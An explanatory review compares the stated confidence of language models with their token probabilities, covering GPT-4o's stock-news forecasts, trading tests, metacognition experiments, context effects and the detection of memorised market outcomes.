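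Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that six uncertainty scores predicted errors better on questions with one plausible answer than on questions with several. This happens because correct replies also look uncertain when a question has several valid answers, so their scores overlap with those of wrong replies, as *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows. A question about tomorrow's price differs somewhat because it will have one right answer, but the text given to the model is compatible with more than one.

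Even a perfect confidence score would have a low AUROC on such questions. Suppose that half of a set of forecasts each have a 50% chance of being right, the other half each have a 60% chance, and a score separates the two halves perfectly. Its AUROC would be 0.55. GPT-4o's AUROC on stock news is about the same, and it may be low more because the market is hard to predict than because of any fault in the score.

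## What a model's stated confidence measures

In a reply such as "A|0.7", GPT-4o generates the 0.7 with the A already in its context. Chen and colleagues write the distribution of the letter s₁ as p(s₁ | P), where P is the prompt, and the distribution of the confidence figure s₂ as p(s₂ | s₁, P). The confidence figure therefore depends partly on which letter the decoding strategy picked.

Averaging over both letters gives the distribution of the figure before the draw:

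p(s₂ | P) = p(A | P) · p(s₂ | A, P) + p(B | P) · p(s₂ | B, P)

Someone who runs the prompt once gets a figure from only one of the two terms. Suppose GPT-4o would state 0.75 on average after an A and 0.65 after a B (the figures are invented). If the two letters are equally likely, the stated confidence for the same news item will average 0.75 in about half of the runs and 0.65 in the rest.

### The same news item, a hundred times

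To see whether this happens in practice, Chen and colleagues picked 500 news items for which the normalised probability of A was between 0.4 and 0.6. The share price had risen that day for half of them. Such items are unusual, since most probabilities in the news data are close to 0 or 1, but the model often gives both answers to them. With a probability of 0.98 for A, a hundred runs would produce only about two Bs. The researchers ran each item 100 times at a temperature of 1 and compared the confidence stated after an A with that stated after a B for the same item.

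| News items | Extra stated confidence after "A" | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.0337 | 0.0038 |
| Probability of A above 0.5 | 0.0432 | 0.0047 |
| Probability of A at or below 0.5 | 0.0216 | 0.0048 |
| Share price rose | 0.0367 | 0.0055 |
| Share price did not rise | 0.0307 | 0.0052 |

The standard deviation of stated confidence in the full sample is 0.106, so the overall difference of 0.0337 is nearly a third of a standard deviation.

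Chen and colleagues call this a bias because the model's uncertainty should depend on the news and not on the letter drawn, but even a coherent forecaster would show some difference between the letters, since the prompt asks how confident the model is in its answer. If the chance of good news is 0.55, the right confidence is 0.55 in A and 0.45 in B. The difference should reverse when B is the more likely letter, but in those cases GPT-4o's stated confidence is still 0.0216 higher after an A.

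The same rows give a rough idea of how closely the stated figure follows the token probabilities. If the stated figure repeated the probability of the letter drawn, and the items were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference would average +0.10 where A is likelier and −0.10 where B is. The actual values match a constant shift of about 0.032 towards A, plus 0.011 where A is likelier and minus 0.011 where B is. The stated figure therefore moves in the same direction as the token probabilities, but only about a tenth as far as it would if it repeated them.

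Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the push and don't choose between them. GPT-4o may arbitrarily favor the letter A, or it may generate higher figures whenever it predicts good news. A always means good news in their prompt, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Rerunning the items with the letters swapped would distinguish them.

### Why so many replies say 0.8

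GPT-4o stated a confidence of exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases. Nearly all the other figures also had one decimal place, with exceptions such as 0.75 and 0.85, although the prompt didn't specify a format. Chen and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the training data, and compare it with GPT-4o's tendency to pick 7 when asked for a random number.

Stated confidence mostly moves in steps of 0.1, so the 0.0337 rise must come from larger increases in some replies, not a small one in every reply. It is roughly what would result if one reply in three went up a step, for instance from 0.7 to 0.8. Clumping also limits how well stated confidence can rank forecasts. If 35% of forecasts share one score, about one pair in eight is tied at that score alone, and stated confidence gives no reason to trust one forecast in the pair over the other.

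Other models behave like GPT-4o in this respect. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B label film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence as a percentage. The model gave eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and turning reasoning on or off didn't change it.

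In practice, a user has few confidence cut-offs to choose from. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's labels would leave the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user would have to move to the next cut-off and discard 39.7%.

The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose is to use the probabilities of the digits as well as the digits themselves. A model that writes "95" could have written other digits in both positions, so they take the average over all of them:

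confidence = Σ_d 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The tens contribute 88 and the units 3.5, so the score is 91.5. If another reply is also 95 and has the same units probabilities, but its tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05, its score is 93. The scores therefore rank two replies whose text is identical.

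On four classification datasets, the method raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630. On the film reviews, a user could now reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels. The method mainly allows finer cut-offs, since it barely improved the ranking (average AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670) or the calibration error (0.235 before and 0.234 after).

The formula is also an approximation. The probabilities of the units digit come from a reply in which the tens digit was already a 9, and they might be different after an 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this because the tens digit makes up most of the score. The need for log-probabilities is a bigger limitation, because the main advantage of stated confidence is that it works without them. The method also would not remove the push towards A, because the letter is still in the context when the model computes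 the probabilities of the digits.

### Rating a supplied answer

In the 500-item experiment, GPT-4o in effect rated its confidence in an answer chosen by a random draw. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) deliberately supplied the answers to general-knowledge and science questions and had five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write only the probability that each answer was correct. Each answer was either the dataset's reference answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and the prompt didn't include its source.

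Confidence averaged only 0.056 higher for the right answer than for the wrong one. The right answer got higher confidence in 32% of pairs, lower in 22%, and the same in 46%. If each tie counts as half, the right answer ranks higher 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some of the supplied "wrong" answers may have been acceptable ones that the grading missed. But when Kim and Kang used only answers that the benchmark itself lists as wrong, the difference was still just 0.083.

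The models gave low confidence to answers that made no sense. When Kim and Kang paired questions with the reference answers to completely different questions, average confidence was 0.183. But the models mostly failed to tell right answers from believable wrong ones.

The models' stated confidence depended more on an answer's wording than on whether it was correct. The trivia dataset lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were right. The main form is also closer to what the models write themselves. It matched 77% of their own correct answers, while the alternative matched 18%. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer.

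These results seem to conflict with the average AUROC of about 0.70 that stated confidence had when the same models rated their own answers. The likely reason is that AUROC compares answers to different questions. A model that states higher confidence on familiar topics than on obscure ones can rank its answers fairly well, even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same question is right. Kim and Kang's pairs are also harder than average, because they leave out questions that no other model got wrong. In stock news, "good" and "bad" are usually both believable answers to the same question, and stated confidence did worst in that situation.

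### Can a model observe its own probabilities?

Chen and colleagues say that stated confidence is weak partly because a language model cannot directly "observe" its inner probabilities. Taken literally, this is correct. Only the chosen token goes back into the context, so if the model answers A, the context is the same whether A had a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

The model may still have information about its own uncertainty. To produce token probabilities, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. When it processes later tokens, it can use the activations of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. If some activations are high when the final probability is high, the model could use them without having the probability itself. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, makes this distinction and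 tests it without asking models how confident they are.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team. It can answer each hard question itself or pass it to a teammate, whose record on earlier questions is in the prompt. A model with usable information about its uncertainty should pass its teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman had already asked the model the same questions outside the game, so he could compare each decision with the model's earlier answer and, for some models, with the entropy of its answer probabilities. He also controlled for cues that anyone could see, such as the question's topic and length.

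Most recent models showed the expected pattern, but weakly. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between having been right earlier and choosing to answer was never above 0.3. The correlation with entropy reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Visible cues often predicted just as well whether a model would answer or pass, and models misused those cues. For example, several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever did better for its team than the stronger of the two players would have done alone.

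In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found a clearer effect in GPT-4o. They asked it 1,000 factual questions with four options, recorded the token probabilities, and then asked the questions again with a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. It was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline for each 0.1 increase in its earlier probability, after calibration. They also added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence one.

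Both results could have a simpler explanation. The fifth option, to decline, competes with the other four for the same probability. Suppose it has a raw score of 3. The model picks the first option if the other four score 4, 1, 1 and 1, but declines if they all score 2, because the fifth option then has the highest score. This can happen without any part of the model monitoring its uncertainty. Adding patterns to Gemma's activations doesn't show which explanation is right, since the researchers built those patterns from the gap between the best option and the option to decline.

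Other results are harder to explain this way. In one version of Ackerman's game, models wrote only whether they would answer or delegate, so the possible answers were not among the options, and the models could still succeed. In the study with the fifth option, stated confidence helped predict when each of the four models would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities. The correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

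A model can have some access to its uncertainty and still not use it sensibly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, a penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 100 only above 99%. The models declined about as often at every penalty, although a simple rule based on their own stated confidence would have avoided large losses. However, Kumaran and colleagues got GPT-4o to decline more often by telling it what confidence threshold to use, so the models may be failing to work out the threshold from the penalty.

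### Where the stated figure comes from

If a model doesn't read its stated confidence off its token probabilities, it must compute it from something else. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for that source inside Gemma 3 27B by changing its activations one token at a time. The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer.

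When the researchers copied the activations at the line break after the answer from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, Gemma's stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. Gemma had therefore evaluated the answer before it reached the request for a rating. Changing the activations at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities of the first answer token, did not affect stated confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

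This fits the earlier experiments. An evaluation of the finished answer will depend on which answer is there, whether the model sampled it or a researcher inserted it. The result also shows that the model's inability to observe its token probabilities only partly explains why its stated confidence differs from them. Gemma had information related to those probabilities at the position before the answer, but its stated confidence didn't rely on it.

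Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Token probabilities did not clearly predict one better than the other.

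A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model shows every answer it rates above 0.7 and withholds the rest, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however often the answers are wrong. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information the models had about correctness, but they are an imperfect measure of it.

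The activations of Gemma 4 31B also support this. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, using activations from just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it. Its best AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66. All these questions had settled answers, so the result may not carry over to forecasts. If it does, a stated 0.8 on a piece of stock news is a better indicator of whether the model would stick to "good news" than of whether the shares will rise.

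## Which of the two signals says more about accuracy

Two finance studies have compared the first-token probability with stated confidence, with opposite results. In a trading test by Chen and colleagues, only the first-token probability improved the results. In the first version of the headline study by Gao and colleagues, both signals helped predict returns, but stated confidence helped far more.

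### Trading with and without the doubtful news

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 360,000 Reuters items that appeared between 4 p.m. and 9 a.m. the next day. Each reply used the format "A|0.7", which supplied both scores. When the market opened, their simulated strategy bought every stock with good news and sold short every stock with bad news (a short sale makes money if the price falls). If a firm had several items, the strategy followed the majority. It closed all positions at the end of the day.

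They then repeated the exercise using only items with a score above a cut-off, and again using only the rest. Each month they chose the cut-off that had worked best over the previous three months, so they never used later returns to choose it.

Investors often judge such strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. A high ratio means the gains were large relative to how much the returns varied. The strategy that used all the news returned 39.56% a year with a standard deviation of 9.34%, so its Sharpe ratio was 4.24.

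| News items used | Annual return (%) | Standard deviation (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.56 | 9.34 | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.62 | 9.63 | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.80 | 25.19 | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.83 | 11.01 | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.55 | 32.83 | −0.11 |

All the news in this table is from after GPT-4o's stated training cutoff. Using inner confidence raised the score from 4.24 to 5.15, a statistically significant improvement (t = 2.84). The score fell to 3.71 with stated confidence, but that drop is not significant (t = −1.28), so there is no good evidence that stated confidence either helped or hurt.

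Chen and colleagues don't test the most important comparison here, 5.15 against 3.71, but their figures are enough for a rough test. The two t-statistics imply standard errors of about 0.32 and 0.41. The standard error of the gap between the two high-confidence portfolios can't be more than the sum of these, 0.73. The gap is 1.44, so its t-statistic is at least about 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. Inner confidence was probably the better signal, at least in this test.

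A real investor would not achieve any of these Sharpe ratios. The American stock market as a whole has a long-run ratio well below 1. The strategy trades hundreds of stocks every day, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trading costs would be high. Most of the profit comes from short sales, and the results are strongest in small, thinly traded firms, where trading is most expensive. The comparison between the scores is still useful because every version of the strategy would face much the same costs.

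### How two similar rankings can give different results

The two scores mostly agree about which items are doubtful. Their rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items, is 0.74, where 1 means identical orders. Their Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, is only 0.38, probably because inner confidence values cluster near their maximum of 0.5 and stated confidence values don't.

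Two scores with a rank correlation of 0.74 can differ more than you might expect. If both followed a bell curve, only about 60% of the items in the bottom fifth on one score would also be in the bottom fifth on the other, so the two filters would remove quite different news.

The two cut-offs also removed different shares of the items. The inner-confidence cut-off removed 18% on average, while the stated-confidence cut-off was, on average, at the 5th percentile. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to stated confidence clumping at a few round figures, which leaves few useful places to cut. They suggest the stated-confidence filter was in effect discarding news at random. That would leave the average return unchanged and make the portfolio riskier, since it would hold fewer stocks.

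Their robustness checks make that explanation doubtful. In these checks, they fixed in advance the share of news in the low-confidence group and broke ties in stated confidence by adding tiny random numbers.

| Share of news in the low group | Inner confidence: return of low and high groups (%) | Stated confidence: return of low and high groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −18.9 and 46.5 | 22.5 and 42.1 |
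| 20% | −13.1 and 49.6 | 14.7 and 38.7 |
| 30% | 18.7 and 49.5 | 16.6 and 43.2 |

If stated confidence sorted the news at random, both groups should have returned about 40%. The low group did worse in all three splits, by 20 to 27 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the sample covers little more than a year, the standard error of the low group's return is roughly 15 to 20 points, and the three splits overlap heavily. Still, stated confidence seems to have sorted the news in the right direction, though less sharply than inner confidence did.

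The high-stated-confidence portfolios had Sharpe ratios of 4.27, 3.78 and 3.89 in the three splits, so only the mildest filter matched the 4.24 for all news. The high-inner-confidence portfolios had ratios of 4.87, 5.03 and 4.74.

### Headlines from Bloomberg

Gao and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on more than 91,000 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. They gave the model the date, the headline and the company's name and ticker, and asked whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the stock price in the short term. The model had to write its answer in braces, followed by a confidence figure between 0 and 1 and an explanation of fewer than 25 words. The confidence figure also came after the answer in the trading test.

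They matched headlines published before the market closed at 4 p.m. to the next trading day's return, and counted later headlines as the following day's news. They then ran their interaction regression with a confidence score in place of memory, once with stated confidence and once with the token probability of the chosen answer. The interaction coefficient was positive for both stated confidence (4.520, t = 11.46) and token probability (0.714, t = 3.13), so forecasts were more strongly linked to returns when confidence was high.

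These two coefficients aren't directly comparable. Each is the effect of moving confidence all the way from 0 to 1, and neither score varies nearly that much. The standard deviation is 0.073 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the token probability. Multiplying each coefficient by its standard deviation gives a fairer comparison:

- stated confidence: 4.520 × 0.073 ≈ 0.33 percentage points
- token probability: 0.714 × 0.054 ≈ 0.04 percentage points

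On average, a one-step rise in the forecast goes with a next-day return about 0.21 points higher. When stated confidence is one standard deviation higher, that increase is 0.33 points larger. For the token probability, the difference is about an eighth as large. (These last two figures are calculated from the paper's tables; Gao and colleagues don't report them.) The effect of stated confidence is very large, perhaps too large for a straight line to describe well. Taken literally, a straight line would imply that the forecasts are useless or worse when confidence is somewhat below average.

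Gao and colleagues estimated the two interactions in separate regressions, so their results don't show whether token probability or stated confidence adds anything once the other is known.

### Why the studies might disagree

The first-token probability carries some information about returns in both studies, so their results conflict mainly on stated confidence. The cause of this conflict is hard to isolate because the studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

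| | Chen and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
| News | Reuters items, with full text | Bloomberg headlines |
| Answers allowed | Good, bad | Good, neutral, bad |
| Period | After the training cutoff | Before the training cutoff |
| Use of the score | Cut-off for discarding news | Interaction in a regression |

Each study's method suits the signal that did better in that study. A percentile cut-off uses only the order of the items, so it works even when most values of inner confidence are nearly the same, but it works badly for a score with many ties, such as stated confidence. Ties aren't a problem for a regression, which can use the difference between a stated 0.8 and a stated 0.9 even if thousands of headlines share each figure.

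The straight-line regression is much less suited to a token probability that is close to 1 for most headlines. It gives about eleven times as much weight to a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 as to a rise from 0.990 to 0.999, although the second reflects a much bigger change in the gap between the model's raw scores. If the useful information is in the ranking near the top, as Chen and colleagues believe, the regression will miss most of it.

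The Sharpe ratio also accounts for the volatility of returns, which the regression does not. When Chen and colleagues discarded the 30% of items with the lowest stated confidence, the return rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, but the standard deviation rose from 9.3% to 11.1%, and the Sharpe ratio fell. A regression on returns could show the same change as an improvement.

This is probably an important part of the explanation, and it would be easy to check. Gao and colleagues could replace the token probability with its percentile rank, and Chen and colleagues could run the interaction regression on their own data, but neither paper does this. The fixed cut-offs show only that the order of the two scores doesn't depend on choosing a new cut-off every month.

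GPT-4o had to call every item good or bad, even those that hardly mattered to the company. A probability near one half would often indicate such an item, so discarding items with that probability should help. Llama could call them neutral, which gave them a forecast of 0, so its answers had already removed much of the unimportant news before either confidence score was used.

A neutral option also changes what a token probability means. If "good" has a probability of 0.6, the other 0.4 may belong mostly to "neutral", in which case the uncertainty is about whether the news matters rather than about its direction. The remaining information in stated confidence may be about how important the news is. Important news moves prices more, so a score that tracks the size of the move would do better in the regression even if it were no better at predicting the direction. This is plausible but untested,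 since neither study ran its prompt both with and without a neutral answer.

All or nearly all of the Bloomberg headlines are from the period that Llama's training data cover. If the model memorized what a stock did, its stated confidence may be high and its forecast right, as with the Kodak headline, which got a confidence of 1.0. That could make stated confidence look like a better guide to accuracy than it would be for new events.

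Chen and colleagues partly tested this by also running their strategy on the year before GPT-4o's cutoff. The Sharpe ratio was 6.49 with high inner confidence, 5.71 with all the news and 5.31 with high stated confidence, the same ranking as after the cutoff. The strategy returned 81% with low stated confidence and 69% with high stated confidence. So using news from before the cutoff isn't enough to make stated confidence the better signal, at least for GPT-4o.

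But the test covers only one year, and Gao and colleagues found that Llama's apparent memory of returns was strongest in 2020. They don't report how either confidence signal performs after the cutoff, which is the biggest gap in their evidence for anyone who wants to use stated confidence on real forecasts.

GPT-4o and Llama may differ in how informative their stated confidence is. In Gabriel and Wang's experiments on trivia questions, the first token's advantage over stated confidence ranged from 0.255 in AUROC for one model to zero for another. GPT-4o also tends to state higher confidence after answering A, so a single cut-off could discard too much of the bad news that produced most of the profit. Neither study reports comparing the two models on the same news, so the effect of the model is untested.

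**The companies.** Stated confidence does better in the trading test when the smallest firms are left out.

| Firms included | High inner confidence | High stated confidence | All news |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.15 | 3.71 | 4.24 |
| Worth over $100 million | 4.06 | 3.01 | 3.36 |
| Above the smallest fifth of New York Stock Exchange sizes | 2.42 | 2.26 | 2.04 |

The figures are Sharpe ratios. In the last row, the strategy based on high stated confidence has a higher ratio than the one that uses all the news and nearly matches the one based on high inner confidence. As Chen and colleagues emphasise, inner confidence has the highest ratio in every row, but most of its lead over stated confidence comes from very small companies. The Bloomberg sample covers roughly 1,600 firms, while the Reuters sample has 2,852 in its smallest size group alone, so the Bloomberg firms are probably larger on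 average. This could explain some of the conflict even if the models do not differ.

### The same answer in a different context

Studies of question answering also disagree about which signal better indicates accuracy, and Kim and Kang show that this is partly because of how researchers measure token probability. A model computes that probability from all the text before the answer, so changing the prompt can change the probability of the same answer.

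In their main experiment, Kim and Kang varied only the text that came before an answer. Five open-weight models answered questions from four datasets, which gives 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade, then placed the answer after three different texts and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

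| Text before the answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
| Original prompt, "Guess:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence, for comparison | 0.702 |

For the same answers, stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability when the token probability is measured after the bare question, but clearly worse when it is measured after the original prompt. The better signal changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result in either context. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the original prompt must have changed their ranking by token probability.

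Most of the improvement came from telling the model to answer briefly. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well lowered it by 0.002 to 0.033, depending on the order in which Kim and Kang made the changes. The instruction to be brief probably helped because a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence. The probability of a one-word answer then depends on how likely the model is to answer that briefly as well as how likely it is to choose that word.

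The level of the scores changed even more than their order. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, and it was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, the average was 0.732, and it was above the models' accuracy in all 20. A cut-off of 0.5 chosen under one prompt would therefore be useless under the other. Kim and Kang found the same kind of shift in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

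They recommend measuring the token probability in the prompt that produced the answer if the model will use it to judge its own answers. This seems right, and it favours the token probability. In that setting, the token probability was ahead of stated confidence by an average of 0.055, and using only the first token instead of the whole answer changed the gap by an average of just 0.026.

The context effect probably doesn't explain the conflict between the finance studies. Both studies measured the token probability in the prompt that produced the forecast, and both prompts listed the allowed answers. When Kim and Kang's prompts asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with just a letter, changing the context moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. For one of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap still moved by more than 0.12 on both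 datasets, so researchers can't assume that asking for a one-letter answer removes the context effect.

### When neither signal is clearly better

The token probability's lead also depends on the kind of answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering mathematics or general-knowledge questions. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.655 for the token probabilities of the whole reply, 0.622 for those of the final answer alone and 0.635 for stated confidence. The researchers chose the prompt for stated confidence from ten candidates by comparing results, which somewhat favored that measure.

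Agreement among repeated answers did much better than any of these measures, with an AUROC of 0.836. Zollo and colleagues measured it by drawing 100 further replies to each question and counting how many agreed with the original answer.

That method adds little for the one-letter forecasts in the trading test. When the model answers without reasoning first, the share of As in 100 replies at a temperature of 1 is only a noisy estimate of the first-token probability of A, which a single query gives directly. If that probability is 0.98, the estimate has a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the difference between 0.990 and 0.999 that Chen and colleagues treat as meaningful.

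## How memorised outcomes enter a forecast and how they are detected

Llama-3.3 may have memorised the outcomes behind some of its correct forecasts on the Bloomberg headlines. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that the forecasts alone can't show which were recalled. Once a model has seen how an event turned out, a correct forecast is equally consistent with reasoning and recall.

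Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare an existing model, whose parameters θ were learned from all its training data, with a hypothetical model, whose parameters θ_t are those the same training would have produced from data available at time t. To find out how well a model could have forecast 2015, a researcher needs the hypothetical model's answers but can only query the existing one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the existing model's answers are compatible with every possible answer from the hypothetical one. Adding "use only data before 2015" to the prompt doesn't help, because it doesn't change the parameters.

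A wrong forecast is no better than a right one at showing whether a model has memorised the outcome. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play an analyst in 2006, and it predicts that house prices will keep rising. The model may not have memorised what happened next, or it may have memorised it and still be imitating the optimistic forecasts that people published at the time.

The proof does not establish how much a model remembers in a given case. GPT-4o remembers a great deal of American economic data. For data from 1990 to September 2023, it recalled the unemployment rate with an average error of 0.03 percentage points and quarterly GDP growth with an average error of 0.15 points. For later data, the errors were 0.26 and 0.95 points. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6%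 of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between 2010 and its real cutoff. For quarters after the real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, but so few quarters had passed that this probably means two right answers out of five.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found a way to check whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later knowledge, without knowing whether its forecasts were right. They gave models figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, told them to use no other knowledge from after a certain date, and asked them to forecast the interest rate a year ahead. They then sent the same prompt with the current date moved far beyond the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would produce the same spread of forecasts both times. None of the modern models they tested did. A failed test shows that the stated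 current date affects the forecast, but not how much this effect adds to accuracy.

### The Kodak query

Individual share prices are harder to memorise than GDP. Gao and colleagues test whether Llama has memorised them by removing the news from the prompt. In their recall query for Kodak, they name the company and ask whether its closing price went up or down on 29 July 2020, and the model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Llama gives "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

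That prompt doesn't mention a government loan or drug ingredients. Llama could in principle be guessing, since it generally answers "up" more readily than "down", but guessing doesn't easily explain such a high probability when "unknown" is an option, so the model has almost certainly stored something about Kodak's famous week.

It is less certain that Llama used this memory when it called the Kodak headline good news, since a loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients sounds like good news anyway. A model can store an outcome without using it. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a study of trading agents built on recent language models, found outcomes stored in GPT-5.6 Luna even when the agent didn't use them.

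### Two measures with one name

The January and June 2026 versions of Gao and colleagues' paper use very different Lookahead Propensity (LAP) scores.

The January LAP measures how familiar the text of the prompt is. The model assigns a probability to each token of the prompt, given the tokens before it. LAP takes the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and computes their geometric mean:

LAP = exp( (1/|S|) · Σ_{n∈S} ln p_n )

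Here S is the set of least likely tokens and p_n is the probability of token n. In a ten-token headline, S contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001, LAP is 0.001. If the model was trained on the headline, the same two tokens might have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, and LAP would be 0.032. LAP excludes more likely tokens because words such as "the" get a high probability in any text.

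Computer scientists developed this score, called Min-K% Prob, to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. In the tests that Gao and colleagues cite, it distinguished training text from other text with an AUROC of 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.88 on copyrighted books. It works better on longer passages, so headlines are difficult to classify.

A model can also find a text easy to predict without remembering the outcome. It can predict the headline "Apple Reports Third-Quarter Results" without ever having seen it. It may also have read an unusual headline but never come across the next day's share price. Gao and colleagues reply that articles about an event and about its aftermath appear close together, so training data that contain one probably contain the other.

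Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, give a stronger reason to doubt scores of this kind. They computed five such scores, including Min-K%, for seven models on 42,800 short prompts about large American companies, dated from 2019 to 2024. They then tested whether the scores could identify which models had training data covering each prompt's date. The raw scores seemed to do well, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.99. But the models that give higher probabilities to almost any text also tended to be the newer ones. When they put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUROCs fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, which is about chance.

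One small model, TinyLlama, still seemed to pass. Its scores separated dates before its cutoff from dates after it with an AUROC of 0.93, but this fell to 0.38 when Roy and colleagues kept only the three months on either side of the cutoff. A score that detected memory should have worked best there, because those prompts differ in little except whether the model could have seen their dates in training. The score probably reflected gradual changes in the text over the years. This makes the January results harder to interpret, since the headlines in that test span twelve years. But the largest of the seven models had 7 billion parameters, a tenth of Llama-3.3's size, and the prompts were templates such as "AAPL stock closed at", so the finding doesn't refute those results.

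The June LAP comes from the recall query:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

The June LAP is roughly one minus the probability of "unknown". A companion score, P(up) − P(down), gives the direction of the recalled move. For Kodak both scores are close to 1. If "up" had a probability of 0.50 and "down" 0.49, LAP would still be 0.99, but the direction score would be 0.01. LAP therefore measures how much probability the model gives to "up" and "down" together, whether or not the outcome is correct, so a model that fabricates outcomes would score as high as one that has memorised them.

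A memory test can also miss memorised outcomes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that such a test can only give a lower bound, because information that one prompt fails to bring out may emerge with another. A headline, for example, contains many more cues than a date. A memory doesn't have to be tied to a particular day either. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026), a study of the lists of numbers with which models represent text, has evidence of this. For the period before January 2023, it attributes to memory 70% of what Llama-2's representation of a firm's identity contributed to predicting returns. A model that has learned which companies did well could answer "unknown" when asked about a particular day and still be more likely to predict the right direction from a headline.

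### From memory to forecast

Gao and colleagues describe the leak from memory into forecasts with two equations. The first splits the outcome into a part that the news justifies, μ(X), and a surprise, ε:

outcome = μ(X) + ε

The second adds some of the surprise to the forecast:

forecast = μ(X) + γ · L · ε

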